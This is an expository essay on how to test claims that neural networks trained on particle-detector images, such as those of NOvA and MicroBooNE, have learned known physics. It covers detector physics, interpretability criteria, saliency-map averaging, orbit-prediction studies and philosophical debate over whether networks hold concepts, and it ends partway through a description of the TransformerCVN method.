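# Do Neural Networks Trained on Particle-Detector Data Learn Known Physics? How the Claim Is Tested

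## How particles appear in detectors and how networks classify them

Particle detectors record the charge or light that subatomic particles release as they pass through matter. In many modern detectors the record is an image, and much of the analysis is working out which particle made which mark. *End-to-end analysis using image classification* (Aurisano and Whitehead, 2022) describes how trained scanners measured photographs of particle trails by eye until the data came too fast for them and chains of reconstruction programs took over. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting millions of adjustable numbers to examples, now do a growing share of the work. The first convolutional network used in a published particle-physics analysis, at the Fermilab neutrino experiment NOvA, selected 40% more of the true electron-neutrino events than older methods did, with no more contamination.

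People who build such networks often say that the networks have learned physics. Shmakov, Yankelevich and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Joint Event-Particle Reconstruction for Neutrino Physics at NOvA*, write that a later NOvA network "discovers several fundamental principles that stem from the standard model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. These principles are mostly concrete, such as that a muon leaves a long thin line and that a photon's shower starts after a gap. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of why particles leave the marks they do and what a network computes when it labels them.

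Neutrinos carry no electric charge and leave no track in a detector. The detector records only the particles produced when a neutrino strikes an atomic nucleus. The point of collision is called the vertex. In a charged-current interaction, the neutrino turns into its charged partner. A muon neutrino yields a muon and an electron neutrino yields an electron, so physicists can tell the type of neutrino by identifying the charged particle.

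### Tracks

A charged particle knocks electrons off the atoms along its path, a process called ionisation. Each collision costs little, less than 100 electronvolts in nine cases out of ten according to Groom and Klein (2019), in *Passage of Particles Through Matter*, but over centimetres of dense matter the losses add up to millions of electronvolts (MeV). Physicists write the energy lost per unit of path length as dE/dx. For particles heavier than the electron, its mean follows the Bethe equation:

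$$\left\langle -\frac{dE}{dx}\right\rangle = K z^2\,\frac{Z}{A}\,\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left[\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2m_ec^2\beta^2\gamma^2 W_{\max}}{I^2}-\beta^2-\frac{\delta}{2}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the particle's charge, $\beta$ is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$. $Z$, $A$ and $I$ describe the atoms of the material, $m_ec^2$ is the rest energy of an electron, $W_{\max}$ is the most energy one collision can transfer, $\delta$ is a correction for the polarisation of the medium, and $K$ is a constant. Two consequences matter for reading detector images. In a given material, the loss depends in practice on speed alone. And because of the factor $1/\beta^2$, slow particles lose much more energy per unit distance than fast ones, while the loss for particles near the speed of light stays close to a broad minimum.

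In liquid argon, the medium of several large neutrino detectors, a muon with 300 MeV of kinetic energy loses 2.1 MeV per centimetre, according to the table *Muons in Liquid argon (Ar)* (after multiplying by the density of argon). After 93 cm the muon still has 100 MeV, and the loss has risen only to 2.3 MeV/cm. It has about 30 cm left to travel, and the loss passes 8 MeV/cm only in the last 7 mm or so. Because the loss changes so little over most of the path, the muon leaves a long, even line. There can be small departures from this line. An electron struck hard enough makes a short side branch (a delta ray), and a stopped muon can decay into an electron that leaves a stub at the end of the track (a Michel electron).

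A proton is about nine times as heavy as a muon, so at the same kinetic energy it moves more slowly and ionises more. Their rate of energy loss depends only on speed, so the muon table also works for protons if its energies and ranges are multiplied by nine. A proton of about 90 MeV moves as fast as a muon of 10 MeV, loses about 8 MeV/cm and stops within roughly 6 cm. It loses energy faster as it slows, so the deposit rises to a sharp maximum, called the Bragg peak, just before the proton stops. In an image the proton appears as a short, bright track, brightest at its far end. A stopping muon also has a Bragg peak, but its peak covers one-ninth the length of track.

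Charged pions are hard to distinguish from muons because they weigh only about a third more and ionise almost identically. Unlike muons, however, pions interact with nuclei through the strong force. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of liquid argon (Ar)* gives a pion interaction length of 106.7 cm, so a pion crossing half a metre of liquid argon has about a 37% chance of a nuclear collision. Such a collision, or a decay in flight, can cause an abrupt bend in the track, called a kink. A kink is a useful but unreliable sign of a pion. Abratenko, Alrashed and colleagues (2020), in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Multiple Particle Identification*, show a simulated pion without a kink and a simulated muon with one caused by scattering.

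### Showers and the photon gap

Electrons are so light that nuclei easily deflect them, and a deflected electron radiates photons. In liquid argon, electrons above about 33 MeV, the critical energy, lose more energy to this radiation than to ionisation. The critical energy for muons is 485 GeV (485,000 MeV), far above any energy in the neutrino experiments discussed here, which is why muons make tracks and electrons make showers. An energetic photon usually turns into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, in the field of a nucleus, a process called pair production. The electron and positron radiate new photons, the photons make new pairs, and the cascade grows until its particles fall below the critical energy. The shower looks like a ragged, widening cone, and in argon about 90% of its energy stays within 9 cm of the axis.

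The natural unit of length for these showers is the radiation length $X_0$, the mean distance over which a high-energy electron loses all but $1/e$ (about 37%) of its energy by radiating. In liquid argon it is 14.0 cm. It also sets how far photons typically travel before converting. A photon has no charge and ionises nothing until it converts, so there is an empty stretch, called the photon gap, between the point where it originates and the start of its shower. An electron produced at the vertex leaves no such gap.

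How long is the gap? Groom and Klein give the high-energy cross section for pair production, the effective target area that each atom presents, as $\sigma = \tfrac{7}{9}\,A/(X_0 N_A)$, where $N_A$ is Avogadro's number. The mean distance to conversion is then

$$\lambda = \frac{A}{N_A\,\sigma} = \frac{9}{7}X_0 \approx 18\ \text{cm},$$

the figure that *FLARE, Fermilab Liquid Argon Experiments* also quotes for photons. Conversion is random, so the fraction of photons that convert within a distance $d$ is

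$$P(d) = 1 - e^{-d/\lambda}, \qquad P(2\ \text{cm}) = 1 - e^{-2/18} \approx 0.105.$$

About one photon in ten therefore starts its shower within 2 cm of its origin, close enough to be mistaken for an electron, and about one in five does so within 4 cm. The formula is accurate to a few percent only for photons above about 1 GeV. In *First Observation of Low Energy Electron Neutrinos*, Acciarri, Adams and colleagues (2016) simulated about 7,000 photons of several hundred MeV and found that 7% converted within the first centimetre, compared with the 5% given by the formula.

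Neutrino interactions of every type can produce neutral pions, which decay mostly into two photons, and mistaking one of these photons for an electron makes the interaction look like an electron neutrino's. Acciarri and colleagues, working with ArgoNeuT, a small liquid-argon detector at Fermilab, found that the gap between the vertex and the shower can be an unreliable guide even when it exists. If nothing visible marks the vertex, the gap can't be measured. Protons or pions that leave the vertex along the shower can hide a gap of several centimetres. One of their electron events has an empty stretch in the middle of its shower because some wires had a faulty connection.

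Electron and photon showers also differ in the trunk, the first few centimetres of the shower. A photon converts into two charged particles that travel side by side, so its trunk holds about twice the ionisation of an electron's. *Accelerator-based Short-baseline Neutrino Oscillation Experiments* (2015) gives a rule of thumb of 2.1 MeV/cm for an electron and 4.2 MeV/cm for a photon. Measured values are a little lower because detectors can measure the most probable dE/dx well, but not the mean. The mean is higher because it includes rare collisions with large energy losses, which most short stretches of track lack. For electrons, Acciarri and colleagues measured a most probable value of 1.76 MeV/cm, compared with a prediction of 1.77. A photon's trunk looks just like an electron's if the photon scatters off a single atomic electron (Compton scattering) instead of making a pair, which happens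 mainly below 200 MeV.

Using only the gap, the ArgoNeuT team picked out 37 electron candidates and 274 photons by eye. A fit to the trunk charge suggested that about 20% (±15 percentage points) of the electron candidates were really photons. Requiring the trunk to deposit less than 2.9 MeV/cm kept 76% of the electron candidates, with 7% contamination from photons. The same cut kept 91% of true electrons in simulation, and the lower figure in the data is roughly what one would expect if about 20% of the candidates were photons. MicroBooNE, a later liquid-argon experiment, automated both criteria. *Measurement of the Flux-Averaged Inclusive Charged-Current Electron Neutrino and Antineutrino Cross Section* (2021) requires a trunk between 1.4 and 3 MeV/cm and a distance from vertex to shower of less than 4 cm.

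Once the cascade is under way, electrons and photons become much harder to tell apart, but a photon's shower still sits deeper on average. In Groom and Klein's fits to simulated showers between 1 and 100 GeV, the point of greatest energy deposit is about one radiation length deeper for a photon than for an electron of the same energy. A classifier could use that displacement without responding to the empty gap before the shower.

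### Two kinds of image

NOvA's detectors consist of plastic cells filled with liquid scintillator, which gives off light when a charged particle crosses it. Planes of vertical cells alternate with planes of horizontal ones, so each event yields two flat pictures, one from above and one from the side. NOvA crops each picture to a pixel map of 100 by 80 cells, covering 14.52 m along the beam and 4.18 m across it. Each pixel has a value from 0 to 255, proportional to the energy deposited in its cell up to a maximum of 278 MeV. On average, fewer than 1% of the pixels are nonzero. Reconstruction software also groups the cells that recorded energy into prongs, each containing the hits assigned to one particle, and each prong can have its own pixel maps.

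MicroBooNE's images come from a liquid-argon time projection chamber, a tank in which an electric field pulls the electrons freed by ionisation sideways towards three planes of parallel wires, 3 mm apart. The wire that picks up a charge gives one coordinate, and the arrival time gives the other, since electrons freed farther away take longer to reach the wires (up to 2.3 milliseconds across the full width). Plotting charge against wire number and time produces one image per plane. For particle identification, Abratenko and colleagues used the plane with the best signal and cropped its image to 512 by 512 pixels, about 1.5 m on a side.

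MicroBooNE images have much finer resolution than NOvA images. A MicroBooNE pixel covers about 3 mm in each direction, so the average photon gap spans about 60 pixels and the trunk a dozen or more. A NOvA pixel covers roughly 15 cm along the beam and 5 cm across it. Photons travel farther in NOvA's lighter scintillator, which lengthens the gap, but a feature only a few centimetres long is too small to resolve. A claim that a network has learned the photon gap therefore rests on quite different evidence in the two experiments.

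### Jets

At particle colliders the typical object is messier. A quark or gluon that leaves a collision at high energy never reaches the detector by itself; it turns into a narrow spray of particles, a jet. Larkoski, Moult and Nachman (2017), in *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider*, review the quantities physicists compute from the pattern inside a jet. The most basic is the jet mass, which comes from adding up the energies $E_i$ and momenta $\vec p_i$ of all the particles in the jet (in units where the speed of light is 1):

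$$m^2 = \Big(\sum_i E_i\Big)^2 - \Big|\sum_i \vec p_i\Big|^2$$

If a heavy particle such as a W boson moves fast enough, the two quarks from its decay land in a single jet, and the jet's mass is close to the W's, about 80 GeV. For example, two dense cores of 250 GeV each, about 0.32 radians apart, give this mass. Jet physicists call these cores prongs, a usage unrelated to NOvA's. An ordinary quark or gluon jet has one prong, a W jet has two and a top-quark jet has three. To count prongs, one can place one, two or three axes in the jet and measure how much energy remains far from the nearest axis. If adding a second axis sharply reduces that energy, the jet has at least two prongs. Many of these observables are also infrared and collinear safe, which means that their values don't change if the jet gains a particle of vanishing energy or if a particle splits into two that travel in exactly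 the same direction. Theorists can therefore calculate them from the theory of the strong force, which makes tests on jets more precise than neutrino images usually allow.

### From image to label

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, the array passes through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer holds small grids of weights called kernels, often three by three. The network places a kernel $w$ over a patch of the input $x$, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position:

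$$y_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

A kernel with positive weights down the middle column and negative weights on either side, for example, gives a large output on a thin vertical line of charge and almost none where charge is spread evenly. Training sets these weights. A simple non-linear step follows, such as replacing negative results with zero, and pooling layers shrink the array by merging neighbouring values. After a few rounds of these steps, each number depends on a large part of the image. The intermediate numbers are called the network's activations. Because each kernel applies the same weights across the whole image, shifting a track shifts its activations by a corresponding amount and otherwise changes them little.

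Some networks must also combine several inputs, such as the pixel maps of all the prongs in an event. Shmakov and colleagues use attention to do this. Convolutional layers first reduce each pixel map to a list of numbers. The network then computes a weight for every pair of lists, scales each list's weights so that they sum to 1, and uses them to mix information from all the lists into that list. A prong's label can therefore depend on the rest of the event, which makes physical sense because a second shower nearby makes it more likely that the first came from a photon produced by a neutral pion's decay.

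The last layer outputs a class score between 0 and 1 for each particle type. In the NOvA network, the scores for a prong sum to one, so a higher score for one type means a lower total for the others. MicroBooNE's network scores five types independently, since one image can contain several particles. For a simulated image with an electron and a proton, Abratenko and colleagues report scores of 0.98 for the electron, 0.99 for the proton, and 0.06 or less for the photon, muon and pion.

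Training starts from arbitrary weights and a set of images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the network's scores are from the labels, and the program repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The procedure doesn't specify which features the network should use, so the network may learn any regularity that lowers the loss, whether or not a physicist would recognise it.

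Two numbers, accuracy and AUC, commonly summarize a network's performance. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest score belongs to the true type. AUC is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold. For electrons and photons, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen electron gets a higher electron score than a randomly chosen photon. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A network's AUC can be much higher than its accuracy because ranking two candidates is easier than naming the right type out of five. On individual prongs, Shmakov and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.3% and an AUC, averaged over pairs of types, of 0.951, compared with 72.6% and 0.932 for the older NOvA network. Neither figure depends on which features of the image produced the scores.

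### Why the labels come from simulation

Training a network takes thousands or millions of labelled images, but in real data nobody knows for certain which particle made a given mark. Physicists therefore simulate the images, usually with two programs in sequence. GENIE simulates the collision between neutrino and nucleus and produces a list of outgoing particles with their energies and directions. GEANT4 then simulates each particle's passage through the detector in small steps, including ionisation, scattering, radiation and pair production. Further code converts the deposited energy into the signals that the electronics would have registered. The labels are correct because the program itself generated each particle. The NOvA network trained on 6.3 million such events, overlaid on real recordings of cosmic rays.

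Abratenko and colleagues left GENIE out of their training because they were concerned that its assumptions about which particles emerge together, and with what energies, might be wrong and might bias the network. Instead, they placed two to four particles at a common vertex, pointed them in random directions with energies drawn uniformly from fixed ranges, and passed them to GEANT4 to produce 60,000 training images. Their concern is well founded, because a network trained on GENIE events could identify a particle partly from the other particles that GENIE tends to produce with it. *Panda Diplomacy* (Young, Jesús-Valls and colleagues, 2026) also describes models of neutrino–nucleus interactions as poorly constrained.

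Training images made without GENIE are still simulated. The gap before a photon's shower and the rise in a proton's dE/dx appear in them because GEANT4 contains the relevant formulas and measured cross sections. A network that learns these features has recovered physics that was deliberately put into its training data. It can just as easily learn an error in GEANT4, which real detector data would then expose. Young and colleagues reduce the dependence on labels by first training their network, Panda V2, on unlabelled images, though these are also simulated. With only a single linear layer and 100 labelled images, the network can then sort the hits in liquid argon into tracks, showers and a few smaller categories with high accuracy.

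## What it means to say that a network has learned a physics principle

A statement such as "the network has learned the photon gap" can stand for at least seven claims. Let $x$ be an image, $f(x)$ the network's photon score and $h(x)$ its activations. The claims are:

- *Sensitivity*: small changes to the pixels in the gap change the score, so the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is large there.
- *Dependence*: closing the gap while leaving the rest of the event alone changes the score.
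- *Replaceability*: a formula built from a few known observables, such as gap length and trunk dE/dx, reproduces the network's decisions.
- *Encoding*: a simple model can read the gap length from the activations, for example because some weighted sum $w\cdot h(x)+b$ comes close to it.
- *Use*: the score depends on the encoded gap length, so changing that value inside the network changes the score.
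- *Conformity to a law*: the output responds to changes in the input as a physical law or symmetry demands. A photon shifted sideways in the detector is still a photon, for instance, so its score should stay the same.
- *Transfer*: what holds on simulated events also holds on real ones.

Few of these claims imply any of the others. For example, a network can depend on the gap and still show almost no sensitivity to it. Many networks compute their final score with the logistic function $f = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, whose slope is $f(1-f)$. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at a score of 0.99. The gap can therefore look unimportant in the photons that the network identifies most confidently, even if closing it would reverse the label.

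Encoding is easy to show because gap length is a property of the image, so anyone can compute it from activations that preserve enough of the image, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers therefore limit themselves to simple probes. The claim that the network uses gap length is stronger, and it implies that the network encodes gap length in some form. Use normally implies dependence too, because changing the gap in the image changes the encoded value and therefore the score, unless another part of the network cancels the effect.

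Replaceability describes a network's decisions on one sample of events and may fail on a sample where the observables are related differently. Conformity can be trivial, because a network that outputs 0.5 for every image respects every symmetry. Transfer has to be checked separately for each of the other six.

### Three equally accurate classifiers

Suppose three classifiers sort a sample with equal numbers of electrons and photons. The gap classifier measures the distance from the vertex to the nearest charge and labels anything above 4 cm a photon. It gets every electron right but mislabels the 20% of photons that convert within that distance, so its accuracy is 90%. The trunk classifier finds the first unbroken stretch of charge and labels the particle a photon if dE/dx over its first few centimetres exceeds 2.9 MeV/cm. The pixel counter labels a shower a photon if it lights few pixels,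 which works because the photons in this sample happen to have less energy than the electrons. The trunk classifier and the pixel counter each get 90% of both types right. The pixel count correlates with gap length and trunk dE/dx, but only because all three differ between electrons and photons.

Although these classifiers are equally accurate, any two of them disagree on 18% of events if conversion distance, trunk charge and energy vary independently within each particle type. The table shows how well the claim that a classifier has learned the photon gap holds up for each one.

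| Claim about the gap | Gap classifier | Trunk classifier | Pixel counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to pixels in the gap | Yes | No | Yes, as to any empty pixel |
| Dependence on gap length | Yes | No | No |
| Replaceability: the 4 cm rule gives the same label | On all events | On 82% | On 82% |
| Encoding of gap length | Yes | Yes, to locate the trunk | Weak, through particle type |
| Use of gap length as evidence | Yes | No | No |
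| Conformity: share of photons mislabelled is $1-e^{-4/\lambda}$ | Yes | No | No |
| What could spoil its accuracy on real data | Dead wires that create false gaps | Wrong charge calibration | Noise, or different particle energies |

If filling in a photon's gap changes a network's label, that does not show that the network has learned the gap, because classifiers that use other features can react the same way. Suppose someone draws a line of charge at 2.1 MeV/cm from the vertex to the shower. The gap classifier switches to "electron" because the gap is gone. The trunk classifier switches too, because the unbroken charge now begins at the vertex and has the density of an electron's trunk. If the gap was 18 cm long, the line also lights about 60 more of MicroBooNE's 3 mm pixels, which pushes the pixel counter towards "electron".

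Sliding the whole shower back to the vertex is a better test because it leaves the trunk and the pixel count unchanged, so only the gap classifier's output changes. Halving the charge in the trunk while keeping every pixel lit affects only the trunk classifier. Simulating electrons and photons with the same energies identifies the pixel counter, because its accuracy falls to about 50% while the other two stay near 90%.

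The trunk classifier encodes the gap length because it has to locate the start of the shower, but a longer gap doesn't raise its photon score. A careless test could still suggest that it uses the gap as evidence. Overwriting the stored starting point would make the classifier read charge from the wrong pixels, which would change its score, though not in any consistent direction. A test of whether a network uses a quantity should therefore check that the score changes the way physics predicts.

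The exponential law allows a stricter test. In a denser material where photons travel 9 cm on average before converting, the gap classifier should mistake $1-e^{-4/9}$, or about 36%, of photons for electrons. There is no reason to expect the other two to follow that formula.

### From accuracy and maps to a principle

People who say that a network has learned physics often argue along these lines:

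1. The network identifies particles accurately.
2. Maps of the pixels that matter most to its output match what theory predicts.
3. Therefore the network has learned the principle behind the prediction.

Accuracy is evidence that a network has learned a physics principle only to the extent that a simpler rule couldn't achieve the same accuracy, and the pixel counter shows how one might. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point out that saliency maps measure sensitivity rather than causal importance, and capture only linear effects. A bright region in a map also doesn't show which feature the network used. For example, the pixels where a shower begins carry information about the length of the gap, the charge in the trunk and the depth of the shower.

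Even a network that depends on the gap may have learned only that distant showers usually come from photons. The principle is that photons convert at random, with a mean distance set by the material, and it also applies to materials and energies absent from the training sample. Showing that a network has learned the principle requires evidence that the network's outputs follow this law, preferably under conditions it didn't meet in training.

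How much a match between map and theory should count depends on how likely it was anyway. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not learned})}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network has learned the principle, and that networks which have learned it produce a matching map 95% of the time. If other networks produce one 80% of the time, a match raises the probability that this network has learned the principle to only 54%. If they produce one 5% of the time, a match raises it to 95%. Researchers rarely know how often networks that haven't learned the principle produce a match, but they can estimate this with null controls, for example by making the same maps for an untrained network.

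Stating the prediction beforehand matters because theory provides many features that a map could match by luck. Suppose there are ten such features, and the map has an independent 20% chance of matching each one. The chance that it matches at least one is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A researcher who names one feature before looking keeps the chance of a lucky match at 20%.

Gambhir and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call an intervention plan. Before interpreting a model, researchers should decide which results would raise or lower their trust in it and what they would then do. They compare this to blinding, which means fixing an analysis before looking at the answer. They warn that without a plan, people can rationalise whatever they find. An importance score that matches expectations shows that the model is consistent with them, but not that it is correct.

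### Understanding the model and connecting it to physics

Gambhir and colleagues also separate two terms that physicists often use interchangeably. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate how a model gets from input to output. Explainability is the ability to map that understanding onto existing scientific knowledge. The formulas that astronomers fit to the density of dark-matter halos are interpretable because each parameter has a clear effect, but nobody can fully explain why the density follows those formulas. Likewise, a researcher may be able to describe the kernels in a convolutional layer without being able to relate them to any physical feature. According to Gambhir and colleagues, a model can't be explainable without being interpretable, because one must identify some part or behaviour of it before relating that to physics.

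By these definitions, a saliency map contributes to interpretability, and "the network has learned the photon gap" is a claim about explainability. How much of either physicists need depends on the task. A fast substitute for a slow simulation can be a black box, as long as its users know where it is reliable and why. A claim of discovery needs a great deal of both. Gambhir and colleagues can think of no scientific task that needs neither, and they regard some explainability as almost always necessary. For a particle classifier, the need seems greatest when physicists can't measure its error rates on real data, because they then have to judge whether the simulation gets the relevant features right.

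*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying, which is checking for a concept that physicists already have, from discovering, which is finding a new one. Tests for the photon gap are verification. Discovery also raises the question of whether a network can have concepts at all.

### Do networks acquire physical concepts?

Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, think that networks may acquire physical concepts, or at least mimic having them. Their main evidence from particle physics is a 2018 study by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who trained a network to find a hypothetical heavy particle among background events. The best clue to such a particle is the invariant mass of its decay products, which is calculated with the same formula as the jet mass. The particle produces a bump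 in a histogram of this mass. The network received only lower-level quantities. Chang and colleagues then used a method they call data planing, which reweights the events to flatten the mass histogram. The network could no longer separate signal from background, and Boge and de Regt conclude that it had recovered the mass information by itself.

That is good evidence that the network's success depended on information about mass, but weaker evidence that it had a concept of mass, because planing would also disable a network that relied on another quantity closely correlated with mass. A further difficulty, noted by Boge and de Regt, is that planing changed the other histograms so little that someone without the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed what was missing.

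On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory, usually one whose qualitative consequences they can see without exact calculation. Theories are built from concepts, so if a network succeeds by using concepts that no human has, physicists get its predictions without understanding the phenomenon. They then need further modelling to connect the predictions to understanding. Boge and de Regt think this could really happen, because networks can classify images well using patterns that people don't recognise as features of the image.

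Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more reluctant to credit networks with concepts. Even on a modest definition, a creature with a concept can combine it with others in new ways and apply it to things that aren't present. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to have the first ability. Boge argues that networks have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that provide some of the same abilities but fail in ways that real concepts don't. A proxy can depend on a cue that works only in the training data, as the pixel counter does. This is the Clever Hans problem, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, the cue is sound but people lack the concept for it.

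One reply is that this standard is too demanding. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) ties concepts to abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. A network then has part of a concept if its activations pick out the things the concept applies to, and more of it if they also capture some of the inferences the concept supports. On this view, a network that recognises gaps in unfamiliar events and draws the right conclusions from them has a concept of the gap, and it is unclear what else having the concept would require. The reply is persuasive about recognition, but a classifier with five fixed outputs provides few ways to test whether it can draw inferences.

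Kästner and Crook, whose objection Boge and de Regt discuss, dispute the link between intelligible models and understanding. They argue that people can learn more about a phenomenon from partly understanding a complex, accurate model than from fully understanding a simple, inaccurate one. Boge and de Regt accept that understanding a model differs from understanding a phenomenon, but answer that if the model becomes a complete black box, scientists lose the qualitative grasp that would let them predict or control the phenomenon. Most particle classifiers are probably partly understood, because physicists can test them for known features.

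Physicists may still learn more about the network than about particles from such tests. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that a network can use meaningful information without being a scientific representation, meaning a model from which people can justifiably draw conclusions about the world. Sullivan (2023) had argued that networks represent their subjects much as highly idealised toy models do. Kieval objects that scientists using a toy model can say what its parts stand for, whereas users of a generic network usually can't. Kieval proposes building theoretical knowledge into the architecture, which gives researchers some reason to expect that what the network learns reflects the real system's structure.

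### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a useful test case because the law is simple and the data are plentiful. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position from a sequence of past positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

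Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network would apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They also trained it on force magnitudes from a larger set of solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the network's outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

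A more general test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' true state, and trained a copy of the network on each. A network biased towards Newtonian mechanics should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This one often did not, and it also often made similar predictions for different states. Vafa and colleagues relate such cases to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict equally well. The three electron–photon classifiers are a small example of this effect.

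The result shows that a network can make excellent predictions without learning the underlying law, but not that transformers can't learn one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and a linear probe of its learned bin representations recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

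Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and varied how many past positions the network received. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, while the parameters of the orbit's ellipse became recoverable with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. They describe the first network as Newtonian and the second as Keplerian, since Kepler described orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them.

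These probes establish encoding, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge they reveal is only implicit. There is a further reason for caution about the force result. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives

$$\vec a_t \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1}-2\vec r_t+\vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

so the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A linear probe could recover much of the force from any network that holds those three positions in its activations, whether or not it computes a force along the way. The 0.9 for the supposedly Keplerian network also shows how high a probe can score on a quantity that may not be the basis of the predictions. And the networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the one that encodes the ellipse best and the force less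 well.

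## Average saliency maps as profiles of particle types

The claim that NOvA's network learned principles of the standard model is based on two kinds of averaged picture. Shmakov and colleagues averaged saliency maps over many simulated particles to get a spatial profile of each particle type. They also averaged the network's attention weights to see which particles mattered most to which predictions. Single saliency maps are noisy and easy to cherry-pick, and averaging addresses both problems. However, some of the steps could produce a physical-looking profile even if the network had learned little physics.

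### The network and its accuracy

The network, TransformerCVN, receives a top view and a side view of each prong, plus the same two views of the whole event. One convolutional network processes all the prongs and a second processes the event. Six attention layers then combine their outputs, and the final layers give each prong one of nine labels and the event one of ten. Three of the prong labels are for photons, divided by whether they came from a neutron, a neutral pion or something else. The network was poor at telling the photon sources apart and at separating the subtypes of charged-current interaction. For comparison with older networks, Shmakov and colleagues merged the labels into five particle types and four event types.

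On average, only about 67 of the 8,000 pixels in a view are lit, so an ordinary convolution kernel would mostly multiply zeros. TransformerCVN applies its kernels only where the central pixel is lit and leaves the other positions empty. This saves computation and keeps the few hits from being diluted, but it makes saliency maps harder to interpret.

Half of the simulated events had the composition of the original beam, which was mostly muon neutrinos, and half were electron-neutrino events. Shmakov and colleagues trained the network on 6.3 million events, chose its settings using another 332,434, and tested it on a further 177,084. The median event had two prongs.

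TransformerCVN identified individual particles with an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier network, ProngCVN, on the same events. The improvement was largest for muons, whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.975. Such figures depend heavily on the sample. Psihas, Niner and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Enriched Identification of Particles with a Convolutional Network for Neutrino Events*, had reported an accuracy of 83.3% for ProngCVN, but they left out prongs longer than 5 m, events that reached the detector's edges, and prongs with too much charge from other particles.

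TransformerCVN did not classify whole events more accurately than the older event network. It scored 0.894 and the older network scored 0.897, although the older one received no separate prong images. Shmakov and colleagues suggest that both are close to the best performance possible on this dataset.

### From one map to an average profile

A saliency map shows the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. If $p_c$ is the network's score for particle type $c$ and $x_i$ is the charge in pixel $i$, then

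$$S_{c,i} = \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

A positive value means that slightly more charge in that pixel would raise the score. Because a prong's scores sum to 1, its nine saliency values at any pixel sum to 0, so a slight increase in charge there can't raise one type's score without lowering at least one other.

The scores come from raw outputs $s_c$ through the softmax function, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. When almost all the probability is shared between photon and electron, the derivative becomes

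$$\frac{\partial p_\gamma}{\partial x_i} \approx p_\gamma(1-p_\gamma)\left(\frac{\partial s_\gamma}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial s_e}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The factor in front is again the slope of the logistic function, so a prong with a photon score of 0.5 counts about 25 times as much in the average as one with a score of 0.99, other things being equal. The resulting profile mostly describes prongs that are hard to classify, which may not be typical of the particle. Differentiating the raw outputs instead would remove this weighting.

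Shmakov and colleagues built their profiles as follows:

1. They made several copies of each prong image, added a little random noise to each, and blurred the copies with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was one pixel. They averaged the saliency over the copies, which gave nine maps per prong, one for each label.
2. They shifted and rotated each map so that the vertex lay at the top centre and the particle's direction pointed straight down.
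3. They kept only prongs shorter than 50 pixels (488 cm) with less than 4 GeV of energy, so that the comparison would bring out subtle differences instead of obvious ones such as the length of a high-energy muon.
4. They averaged the aligned maps for each particle type.
5. They subtracted one type's map from another's for every pair of the five main types. A photon-minus-electron map, for example, shows where extra charge favours "photon" over "electron".
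6. They added up the saliency across the width of the map, leaving a one-dimensional profile of saliency against distance from the vertex.

The difference maps come in two versions. One uses every prong for every map. The other uses only true examples of the favoured particle, so the photon-minus-electron map uses only true photons.

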